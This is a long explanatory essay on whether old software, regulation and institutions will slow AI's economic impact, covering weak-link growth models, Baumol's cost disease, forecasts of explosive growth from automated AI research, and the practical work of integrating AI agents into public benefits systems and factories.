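# Will old software, heavy industry and institutions slow the economic effects of AI?

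## What the claim says and what it does not say

Artificial intelligence (AI) affects the economy through diffusion, which is the spread of a technology through firms, households and public bodies, including the changes in organisation, habits and law that its use requires. Earlier technologies of comparable reach diffused slowly. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam power came only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. Steam-powered trades were at first too small a part of the economy to have much effect on the whole, and the full benefit came only after employers had moved their workers into factories. Many economists and engineers expect AI to spread slowly too, because it must work through old software, physical plant that takes years to build and institutions that adapt slowly. Others think the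 comparison fails because AI can do the work of adaptation itself.

The claim is that even if AI can do most cognitive work (the reading, writing, calculating and planning that fill an office day), the economy will change over decades rather than years. The best-known version comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they put the transformative effects of AI "on the timescale of decades". In a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that they expect this "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". So disappointing or impressive models are not evidence either way. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point to some new readers, who had come to agree with them in 2025 after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5.

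The conditional form also explains how two forecasters can seem to contradict each other and both turn out right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and the human authors checked. It distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity or jobs. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 are forecasting different events. In the review, "economic skeptics" are people who may accept fast technical progress but doubt fast economic change, and they place the transformation in the 2040s or later.

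The claim does not depend on AI staying weak, but the scope of its if-clause is less clear. Narayanan and Kapoor, the claim's best-known proponents, mean the clause to cover even AI that improves its own design. They argue that many limits on an AI system lie outside it, where a better design cannot remove them. But in a footnote to the guide, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement arrives.

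*AI as Normal Technology* does not predict small economic effects. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and place their expectations for jobs towards the aggressive end of what economists predict. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses the internet as a model. Most knowledge work now runs through the internet, and it badly damaged some professions, but its effect on productivity was small, and all of this took a few decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety is separate, so a reader can reject it and still accept what they say about the economy.

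### Productivity and explosive growth

Productivity means output per hour worked or, on a broader measure, output per unit of all inputs combined. A technology can raise the level of productivity once, or it can raise productivity growth for a long time. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example of a one-off increase. Productivity grew faster while light bulbs were spreading. The boost to growth faded once the market was full, but output per hour stayed at its new, higher level.

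Output per person in the United States has long grown by roughly 2 percent a year, which doubles it about every 35 years. Explosive growth means that the rate keeps rising, far beyond 2 percent, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Sarma and colleagues cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a *slow* takeoff, which gives an idea of the scale under debate. In such a takeoff, world output doubles over four years (about 19 percent a year) before it first doubles within a single year.

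### Delay, ceiling and order

People who say friction will slow AI down may mean different things, and they often offer evidence for one claim as if it supported another.

People who make this claim may mean that friction delays AI's full economic effect but does not prevent it. Suppose AI will eventually double output per hour. If the doubling takes ten years, it adds about 7 percent a year to productivity. If it takes forty, it adds less than 2 percent a year, and many people would live through it without noticing a sudden change. Steam fits this reading because its full effect on productivity also came late.

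They may instead mean that friction limits the size of the change, so part of the gain never comes. A sector that AI cannot improve may hold down the total gain. Competition can have a similar effect. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is so intense in legal services and scientific research that each side uses its new productivity to outdo the other, and society gains little. They also find that AI tends to speed up steps that earlier software had already made fast, while the bottleneck is another step in the workflow, often one constrained by regulation.

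Or they may mean only that friction determines which sectors change first. A firm that keeps all its work in digital files can quickly start using an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps), but a hospital or a building contractor cannot. Hardly anyone disputes this, and it implies little about AI's total economic effect.

Electricity is usually described as a case of delay without a ceiling. If there were a ceiling but no delay, every firm might adopt AI within two years and output per hour might jump by a tenth, after which growth would fall back to 2 percent. If software changes this year and construction in 2050, growth in between could be explosive or ordinary, depending on how much the fast sectors can achieve without the slow ones. Showing that one industry changed very quickly therefore refutes neither the delay nor the ceiling for the economy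 as a whole. Flat productivity figures are some evidence of a delay but almost none of a ceiling.

### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor reach their "decades" by dividing the path from laboratory to economy into stages, each with its own speed limit. A review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell illustrates their stages with law. Creating the next language model is invention, and building a better legal research tool on top of it is innovation. Law firms then have to take up the tool, which is the slow part. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that sets the framework against a scenario of sudden superintelligence, splits this part into adoption, when individuals, teams and firms choose to use a product, and diffusion, when processes, organisational structures, laws and norms change to support it. In his slides, Narayanan calls the last stage "adaptation" and uses "diffusion" for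 adoption and adaptation together.

| Stage | Who has to act | Narayanan's example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same few approaches |
| Innovation | Product developers | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps its users | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
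| Adoption | Individuals, teams, firms | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn |
| Diffusion (narrow sense) | Organisations, legislators, professions | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

The column of measures shows which stage a result is evidence about. A model passing the bar exam is a result about invention, and Narayanan points out that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. The same caution applies to later stages. A developer can now offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready, which no maker of electric motors could do. In response, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used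 them on a given day.

One part of the framework doesn't fit the conditional well. Narayanan holds that AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows innovation, as it did for decades with self-driving cars. If that were true in every field, capable AI would arrive late, and we could put off asking what happens after it arrives. But in mathematics and programming, at least, capabilities have kept rising quickly.

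### Ramani and Wang's essay of 2023

Two years before Narayanan and Kapoor, *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gathered the scattered arguments into one case. Arjun Ramani, a journalist at The Economist, and Zhengdong Wang, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, wrote it for the online magazine The Gradient. They argued that only strong evidence should persuade anyone to expect growth much above 3 percent a year, because trend growth in output per person in the world's leading economy never passed that rate through mechanised farming, steam, electricity and the internet. They defined transformative AI by its effect on productivity growth, not by test scores, because a list of tasks drawn up beforehand may omit the ones that turn out to matter.

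The essay then argues that bottlenecks would limit the gains from AI. In an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings, a hundredfold gain in writing speed might only double output. Similarly, if AI summarises research papers but a person must still pipette the fluids, the pipetting limits how fast the research can go. The essay also raises technical doubts. Robotics lagged far behind language models, high-quality training text might run out by 2026, and much expertise is tacit, meaning that the experts have never written it down and perhaps could not.

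The last part is about society. Train drivers on the London Underground earned close to twice the national median, even though technology that could wholly or partly replace them had existed for decades. Housing, energy, transport and health care made up over a third of American output, and regulation and complex physical processes slow every improvement in these sectors. Ramani and Wang concluded that clearing some of the hurdles may not be enough, because the rest would still limit AI's effects. They expected AI to matter about as much as the steam engine did. Their argument is mainly about how large AI's effects can be, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that the effects will be delayed.

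The technical doubts have held up worst. Ramani and Wang wrote that another tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, would need hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of extra hardware, and they quoted analysts at SemiAnalysis calling this impractical. But large technology firms now spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, according to Sarma and colleagues, who also estimate that training compute for the leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At that rate a tenfold increase takes between fifteen and twenty months. Ramani and Wang also took OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5 for some time as a hint that scale was losing its appeal, but OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and several successors. Their worry about data may yet prove right, since a later estimate is that the stock of good public text will run out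 between 2026 and 2032. Developers have meanwhile made large gains with techniques they apply after a model's initial training (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*).

Because of those gains, the claim can no longer rest on models being weak. In 2025 leading systems reached gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. Bengio and colleagues report that by February 2026 agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a looser standard, the length of task that a system completes half the time. In December 2025 it estimated this at nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026 its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, listed an early version of Claude Mythos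 Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR warned that it could not measure reliably beyond that point with its tasks. These results are in mathematics and software, and Bengio and colleagues also list failures at counting objects in a picture and at recovering from basic errors in long workflows. The if-clause is not yet satisfied, but it is much closer to being satisfied than it was in 2023.

The social and economic part of Ramani and Wang's essay, including the point about train drivers, does not depend on the compute forecast, with one exception. They cited an estimate that 19 percent of jobs had at least half of their tasks exposed to GPT-4, and inferred that the remaining 80 percent or so were nowhere near full automation. That estimate is based on a 2023 model, so it is weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

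Readers most often objected that AI would soon automate AI research, and that the resulting intelligence would clear the other hurdles. Ramani and Wang called this a narrow path, because many of the same hurdles stand in the way of automating research. Their reply is also less convincing now where those hurdles are reasoning and programming, but it is as convincing as before where they are laboratory work, construction or a regulator's consent.

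### Could AI install itself?

A deeper objection is that the history is accurate but doesn't apply to AI. People had to move workers into factories to use steam engines and redesign the factory floor to use electric motors, and they did so at the speed at which people learn and argue. An AI agent that can do most cognitive work could do much of this work itself. It could read the old program, write the connection to the new one, and answer the staff's questions while they get used to it.

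Sarma and colleagues treat this as one of the central disagreements in forecasting. Those who expect rapid diffusion argue that highly capable systems would adapt to each organisation, solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job, and that companies and countries that wait will fall behind their rivals. Some add that even partial automation of cognitive work speeds up the automation of the rest. Those who expect slow diffusion reply that getting regulatory approval, settling liability and building infrastructure take time however capable the AI is, and that workers and voters may resist. They think diffusion should be measured by how deeply firms build AI into their work, not by how many people sign up for a chatbot.

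Present data can hardly settle this, because we would see fast uptake with little effect on national statistics both if integration were truly slow and in the early years of a technology that later transforms everything. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens argues against Narayanan and Kapoor that even if effects arrive gradually at first, as they may, AI need not be continuous with past technologies. That logic is right, and by the same logic, quick uptake of a chatbot doesn't show how an agent would fare inside a hospital.

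People still do much of the work of installing AI. Narayanan and Kapoor mention OpenAI's "Forward Deployed Engineers", who help customers such as the farm-machinery maker John Deere fit AI into their operations. They read this as a sign that AI companies have accepted the hard work of adoption. It could also be a sign that adoption lacks skilled labour, which capable agents would supply.

Much then depends on what an installer is waiting for. Some firms wait for an engineer who understands their legacy system, the old software or hardware that they still depend on and find hard to replace, and capable agents could shorten that wait drastically. Others wait for a regulator or a court, and even if an agent drafts the application overnight, the firm must still wait for the hearing. Others wait for a transformer or a new building, and AI helps only as far as it speeds up manufacturing and construction.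 Many cases involve more than one of these delays. Air traffic control, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the problems this causes have become obvious. They blame institutions that cannot reform themselves. If they are right, better software engineers, human or artificial, will not be enough. But part of the trouble may be that replacing a system in constant use takes more careful engineering than anyone has been able to pay for, and in that case agents could remove that part.

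## Why one slow input can hold back a whole economy

If AI agents ended every delay caused by a shortage of engineers, but the waits for regulators, courts and construction crews stayed as long as before, the gain to the economy would depend on how badly it needs the work that stays slow. Economists call a task a weak link if production cannot do without it and its slow improvement limits total output. The usual illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although the rest of the machine was sound.

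The history of computing is the best reason to take this idea seriously. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which someone in 1970 learns that computing power will become 100 million times cheaper over the next half-century. Few people would have predicted that American growth would stay at about 2 percent a year, as it did. The Stanford economist Charles Jones attributes this to weak links, the slow tasks that limit overall output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he writes that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

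### The weak-link model

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models output as the result of many tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When a task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the others, firms use about σ percent more of it. If σ is below 1, every task is essential.

The formula is simplest with two tasks and σ = 1/2. Write Y for total output, Y₁ and Y₂ for the amounts of the two tasks, and a₁ and a₂ for their importance:

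1/Y = a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂

Now let the first amount grow without limit. Its term shrinks to zero, and output stops rising at Y₂/a₂. An infinite amount of the first task has bought a finite gain. For any σ and any number of tasks the formula becomes:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …

With σ below 1 the exponent is negative, so here too each term shrinks towards zero as its task becomes abundant.

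In a competitive market, each term on the right, as a fraction of the total, equals the share of spending that goes to that task. Let s be the combined share of the tasks that AI takes over, and let AI become infinitely productive at them. Their terms vanish, and the right-hand side falls to (1−s) of what it was. The left-hand side must fall by the same proportion. Undoing the exponent then gives Jones and Tonetti's result:

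new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. With σ = 1/2, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 percent. That share covers the software publishing industry but not the programmers who work for banks and carmakers, though even doubling it would raise the gain to only about 4 percent. Jones and Tonetti then consider all cognitive work, which they put at half of labour's income, or a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, their preferred value, making this work infinitely productive would raise output by 19 percent (they print a factor of 1.18, but the formula gives 1.19). The table shows these cases and some larger shares, calculated with the same formula.

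| Share of spending on the tasks AI takes over | Output multiplied by, σ = 0.3 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The same technical achievement adds a good decade's growth to output when σ = 0.3, but more than triples output when σ = 3/4.

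Jones and Tonetti also assume that nothing else changes, so the office workers whom AI replaces produce nothing afterwards. If those workers moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the labour in those jobs would double, and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48 percent instead of 19. Most accountants would need more than a year to become good electricians, so 19 percent is nearer to the immediate effect and 48 percent to what might follow after retraining.

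### Amdahl's law and the 100-fold writer

Infinite productivity sounds like a wild assumption, but a large finite speed-up gives nearly the same answer. If AI makes the tasks k times as productive and σ = 1/2, their term is divided by k instead of vanishing, and output is multiplied by

1/((1−s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this expression Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. In his version, s is the fraction of a program's running time that extra processors can speed up, and the rest of the program limits the gain. The expression describes an economy with σ = 1/2 if people stay in their jobs. If workers and machines can move freely to the slow tasks, it describes an economy with σ = 0, where tasks combine in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a recipe.

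In an example from Ramani and Wang's essay in The Gradient, AI speeds up writing a hundredfold, but the output of an economy that makes think-pieces and buildings only doubles. Setting the law's expression equal to 2 with k = 100 gives s = 0.505, so the example is right for an economy that spends about half its income on think-pieces. Most of the gain comes early, since a tenfold speed-up would already multiply output by 1.8. At σ = 0.3, the economy would have to spend about 80 percent of its income on writing before output doubled. Ramani and Wang concede in a footnote that the exact numbers depend on how demand responds to prices and incomes.

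Another of their footnotes compares bottlenecks to Gustafson's law in computing, but that law is the standard reply to Amdahl's. It says that people given more processors tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. The economic counterpart would be new products that make heavy use of whatever has become cheap. Jones and Tonetti's model excludes such products. Its set of tasks never grows, and an invention can only supply a new way of doing an old task, as when a GPS-guided tractor replaces an ox and a plough. They tried a version with new varieties of goods and report that it gave many of the same predictions, but they left it for later work.

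### Baumol's cost disease

When one sector becomes much more productive and σ is below 1, spending moves to the sectors that did not improve. In the 100-fold example, writing falls from half of all spending to about 1 percent, and buildings take up the rest. The economist William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s. He and William Bowen illustrated it with a Schubert string quartet, which needs as many players as it did when Schubert wrote it. The players' wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. This is Baumol's cost disease, and Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok use it to explain why health care and education have become expensive while televisions and food have become cheap. As spending moves to the slow sectors, the growth of the whole economy depends more and more on their growth.

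Computers show the same pattern. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though the quantity of computing has grown enormously. They read the fall as a sign that σ is below 1. In their model, however, the share falls when computers improve at the tasks they already do and rises when they take over new ones. So the decline since 2000 also suggests that computers were not taking over new tasks fast enough to offset their falling price. People now disagree about whether AI agents will.

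### How fast machines have taken over tasks

In the model, a firm hands a task to machines once they become cheaper than people. At that point the two cost the same, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 (in output per unit of all inputs combined) would not have happened. Machines would have kept getting better at the tasks they already did, but the slower-improving tasks left to people would soon have limited the gains.

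This history depends on two numbers. Jones and Tonetti base one of them, σ, on published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. A survey by Gechert and colleagues finds a value of 0.3, while recent studies find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Those estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks when wages rise, so σ for a fixed set of tasks should be lower, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

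The other number is the automation rate, the fraction of the tasks still done by people that machines take over each year. No statistical office measures it, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it from the literature. They first asked for a list of at least 100 essential tasks in each sector, limited to tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. Then they asked what percentage of each task was automated in years roughly a decade apart, and averaged the answers, giving every task equal weight. The estimated automated share for private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, an average automation rate of 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks a year. The estimated rate for the computer industry was 4.2 percent.

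Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement", which seems fair. In their published instructions for the motor industry, they tell ChatGPT to consider the fraction of *farms* that have automated a task, presumably a leftover from the instructions for agriculture. They have not yet repeated the exercise enough times to estimate its error, but they plan to.

The automation rate determines how much of the growth in labour productivity the model attributes to automation. Labour productivity in private business, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year. Automation raises it by concentrating the same workers on fewer tasks, and in the model this adds the automation rate divided by (1−σ), or 1.7/0.7 = 2.4 points a year. That leaves about −0.1 percent a year for people getting better at their tasks and for everything else. Productivity in the broader sense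 still grew by 1.2 percent a year, so that growth must have come from better machines. Because capital receives 35 percent of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people.

If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is twice the true rate, people's own improvement could be as high as 1.1 percent a year, and the machines' minimum lead shrinks from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. In the software industry, the minimum lead becomes negative. Jones and Tonetti report these figures in a robustness table but do not rerun their simulations with them. Their estimates have also changed between drafts. Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduces an abstract from February with a lead of at least 5 points, which the March version lowered to 3. The summary of their February talk in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026)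 attributes around half of past growth to automation. The March version includes a warning that the numbers may change.

### Simulating the next fifty years

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. A fixed share of output pays for research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines much more than people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. They call this a flywheel. Its effect is countered by new ideas becoming harder to find. In their calibration, research spending must grow by 3 percent a year to keep the stock of ideas growing by 1 percent.

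They run the model twice. In the first run, AI continues the historical trend in private business, and machines keep their lead of 3.6 points. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than under constant growth. In the second run, machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, where the lead was 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. By May, in slides for a talk, Jones (2026) had raised the fast-case growth figures to 7.3 percent by 2030 and 13 percent by 2040, and the slow-case figures by about a tenth of a point.

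Neither run is a forecast. The fast one starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual American trend. In the slow one, growth figures look the same for 75 years whichever of the three endings is coming: people always keep some tasks, people lose all of them, or people's share dwindles towards zero.

The gap between the two runs comes mostly from the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the flywheel with a number, Φ. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1. With σ = 0.3 and their other values, Φ is roughly (0.5 + 1.43x)/3, where x is the automation rate in percent. The measured rate of 1.7 percent puts Φ just below 1, and a rate of about 1.75 percent would bring it to 1. The computer industry's rate gives a Φ of about 2. If the true rate were half of what ChatGPT reported and nothing else changed, Φ would be below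 0.6, too low to sustain even today's growth.

That threshold deserves little weight because growth changes very slowly on both sides of it. At the paper's more exact value of 0.95, growth eventually settles at 19 percent a year, but the economy takes far more than a century to reach that rate. At a value slightly above 1, the explosion could be a thousand years away. This slow change is a reason to expect a long delay in AI's effects, but not to expect them to be small in the end. The gains from automation have a ceiling only if some tasks can never be automated. If people must always do 5 percent of tasks, infinite automation of the others raises output about 3.6 times at σ = 0.3, and growth then falls to the pace at which people improve.

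### Research aimed at the bottlenecks

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in such a model is specific to AI. He was commenting on an earlier version, in which output was 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion might come some time after 2100, but his points also apply to the March version. One is that the model assumes every new idea improves machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, while real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the money would be. Jones himself says in his slides that weak links are scarce and therefore earn high returns.

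The history of health care, education and construction is a good reply to Coey's objection. The rewards for making these sectors more productive have been enormous for generations. Whatever research those rewards attracted is already reflected in the data, and the sectors still lag. The objection is stronger if the lag came from a shortage of good researchers, because AI could supply more of them, than if it came from regulation or from customers who want a human teacher or nurse.

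Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model, as a third input besides capital and labour. The slow growth of human labour is the main constraint in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, and investment could increase the number of digital workers quickly. The model can already represent a digital worker as a machine that suddenly becomes good at many tasks, but its machines don't improve that suddenly, because Jones and Tonetti fitted their progress to data that end between 2017 and 2023. Coey similarly doubts that values estimated from the past 40 years or more will hold as AI advances, since AI may make earlier research easier to find and recombine. He admits that it would take another model to beat this one, and he doesn't offer one.

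The blogger Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. He argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour. This follows from the model, where output grows in proportion to machines once they can do everything. But the model includes only machines and labour. In a real economy where machines had replaced labour, the next weak link could be energy, land or the time that physical processes take, and σ would matter again. He expects energy to be such a limit. His forecast therefore depends on capable robots arriving early, and on how quickly machines could build more machines and the power plants to run them.

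### When AI does the research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct challenge to the case for slow acceleration. It models research as a set of sectors in which progress in one makes researchers in the others more productive. Automation then sets off two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better AI improves research, including research on AI. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to become harder to find.

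They calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and other sectors automated by only 5 percent, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the model becomes infinite. In practice, growth becomes so fast that the model no longer applies. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result "if task automation advances sufficiently fast".

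That condition makes the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti narrower than the gap between six years and half a century suggests. Both models include a feedback loop and allow for bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti assume that machines take over the remaining tasks at a pace fitted to past decades, while Davidson and colleagues examine what follows once software research is fully automated. The strength of the loops is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still lists measuring the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, including economic feedback, as a task for future research.

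Research has weak links too. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (not the Jones of the slides), shows that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. Jones (2025) applies this to fields from cancer drugs to software design. By the formula above, infinitely fast AI that took over tasks that make up half the cost of research would only double its pace at σ = 1/2. More copies of the same AI would not help with the other half. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that numbers cannot always replace ability. If they could, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform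 from how much it gets done at those tasks with a given amount of computing.

Even if AI could do every research task, progress might still be limited because some steps have to wait for the results of others. Doubling all the inputs to a factory at least doubles its output, because a second factory can copy the first. But two research teams that make the same discovery are worth little more than one. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) uses this difference to criticise the standard growth models, in which enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell imagines trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes with today's tools. They would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds, with later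 rounds depending on the results of earlier ones.

Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at the same time. Examples include an accurate simulator of the production line, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or parallelization technology. If parallelization technology improves as fast as research effort grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly but still faster than technology in general, an explosion comes later. If it improves more slowly still, automated research may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

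Trammell does not claim to know which case is real. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share their code and notes without years of training. He expects this to bring a large one-time improvement. But some training runs and experiments have to wait for the results of others, and extra computers do not shorten that sequence, although faster chips would. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly finds, using a different model, that when research effort is very high, the length of the development cycle limits how fast improvements can build on one another. Trammell proposes measuring the effect by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Until someone runs such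 experiments, his argument is a better reason to distrust precise dates, including the six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation, than to expect no acceleration at all.

### A fixed set of tasks or a growing one

Jones and Tonetti's first formula calculates how much richer we would be if AI became perfect at today's software tasks but never took over any others. People tend to repeat the result without the rest of the paper, because "Infinite software would make us 2 percent richer" is easy to remember and sounds like a general prediction about AI.

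The gains grow as AI improves more of the economy's tasks. Suppose we divide all tasks into three parts, each with a third of today's spending, and AI becomes infinitely productive at one part after another. At σ = 0.3, the first step raises output by 19 percent. All spending then goes to the two remaining parts, so the second step affects half of the economy and raises output by another 35 percent. After the third step, no slow tasks remain to limit output, and it becomes infinite in the formula. The steps are equally large by today's prices, but each one raises output more than the last because fewer slow tasks remain. The effect of any one step is therefore a poor guide to the effects of the others. The formula doesn't include time, so it can't show whether the three steps would take five years or two hundred.

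Estimating dates requires the automation rate, which is the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. While the division of income between capital and labour stays stable, each percentage point on that rate adds about 1.4 points to growth at σ = 0.3. At the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, machines take over half of the remaining tasks in about 41 years. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2 percent, they do so in 16 to 17 years. For the 30 percent growth that Bayesian Investor expects, machines would need to take over about a fifth of the remaining tasks every year, even as the easy ones run out. The weak-link model allows such a rate, but it is far higher than any in the historical data.

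Firms in the model also switch to machines as soon as machines are cheaper, without waiting for a contractor, a permit or a connection to an old database. The measured rate of 1.7 percent already reflects past delays in installing machines, because a task counts as automated only to the extent that real firms have stopped using people for it. How far AI can raise that rate depends on how much of the delay came from machines that could not yet do the work, and how much came from the difficulty of putting capable machines to use.

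## Connecting AI to existing software and data

Even if an AI agent can process benefit claims in a test, it can't do so in a benefits office until it has permission to open the records, a way to read and change them, knowledge of what the entries mean, and a person who will answer for its decisions. Integration is the work of supplying these things. A more capable model may do some of that work, but people and organisations control the rest.

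### A Pension Credit claim

Pension Credit is a British benefit that tops up the income of poorer pensioners. People can apply online, but case workers then re-enter the information into several separate legacy systems, according to the *State of digital government review* (2025) by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Suppose the benefits office wants an AI agent to handle a claim from start to finish.

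The agent needs an account on each of those systems, and someone has to decide which records it may open and whether it may change them. The benefit amount depends on the claimant's income and savings, so the agent may also need information that other public bodies hold. DSIT found that public bodies worry about combining salary, immigration and address data, because this could make fraud easier and start disputes over who should detect it. These bodies negotiate data-sharing agreements slowly and have little power to enforce them, so the claim can stall before the agent starts work on it.

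Next, the agent needs a way to read and write the records. Modern programs exchange data through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program can send to another. The British tax authority, HMRC, still has systems written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and these need extra software to share data through an API. Many public bodies also lack a standard way to connect systems, so engineers build each connection separately. Linking every pair of systems would take 45 connections for ten systems and 1,225 for fifty, whereas a common standard would require only one connection per system.

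An agent connected to an office's systems can still misinterpret their data. If one system records weekly income before tax and another records monthly income after tax, the agent could copy both figures correctly and still pay the wrong amount. If two systems show different addresses, it has to determine which one the office trusts. The answer may be in a manual, or only an experienced case worker may know it.

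Finally, if the agent refuses a valid claim, the pensioner needs someone who can reverse the decision. An office may therefore require a case worker to approve every award. If approval takes a fifth as long as the whole claim used to take, each case worker can handle at most five times as many claims, however fast the agent is.

### Paper records, isolated machines and reluctant owners

The most detailed description of this work is a 2024 essay about integration in industry by a former employee of Palantir, a company that sells data software to large organisations. She worked there in 2016 and 2017, and the essay is based on her experience rather than on measurement.

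A factory that wants to use AI to find the causes of its quality problems needs its data in one place, as a table. In her experience, many factories had nothing like that. Lab notebooks, quality reports and work orders might exist only on paper or as unsearchable scans. She had heard of a large aerospace manufacturer that kept its quality test results as scanned handwritten forms, which made it very hard to see whether a fault was becoming more common. Newer machines record sensor readings and settings changes, but often only in their own memory, so the team running one machine in a chip factory might not see the data from the next. Engineers followed a few measurements and ignored or deleted the rest.

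Before anyone could analyse such data, someone had to obtain it, digitise what was on paper, put it into a consistent form, and set up computers to store and serve it. Obtaining it was hard because people didn't want to hand it over. A vendor could find it easier to sell software for millions of dollars than to get the data the software needed to work. Some of the reluctance was sensible, because chip makers fear industrial espionage, and some keep whole sites off the internet. One company made potential vendors spend more than $1 million on a secure room before it agreed to buy anything. In large firms, departments sometimes had security rules that contradicted one another. But some employees feared that the software would replace them or make their work look bad, and others were too busy to help.

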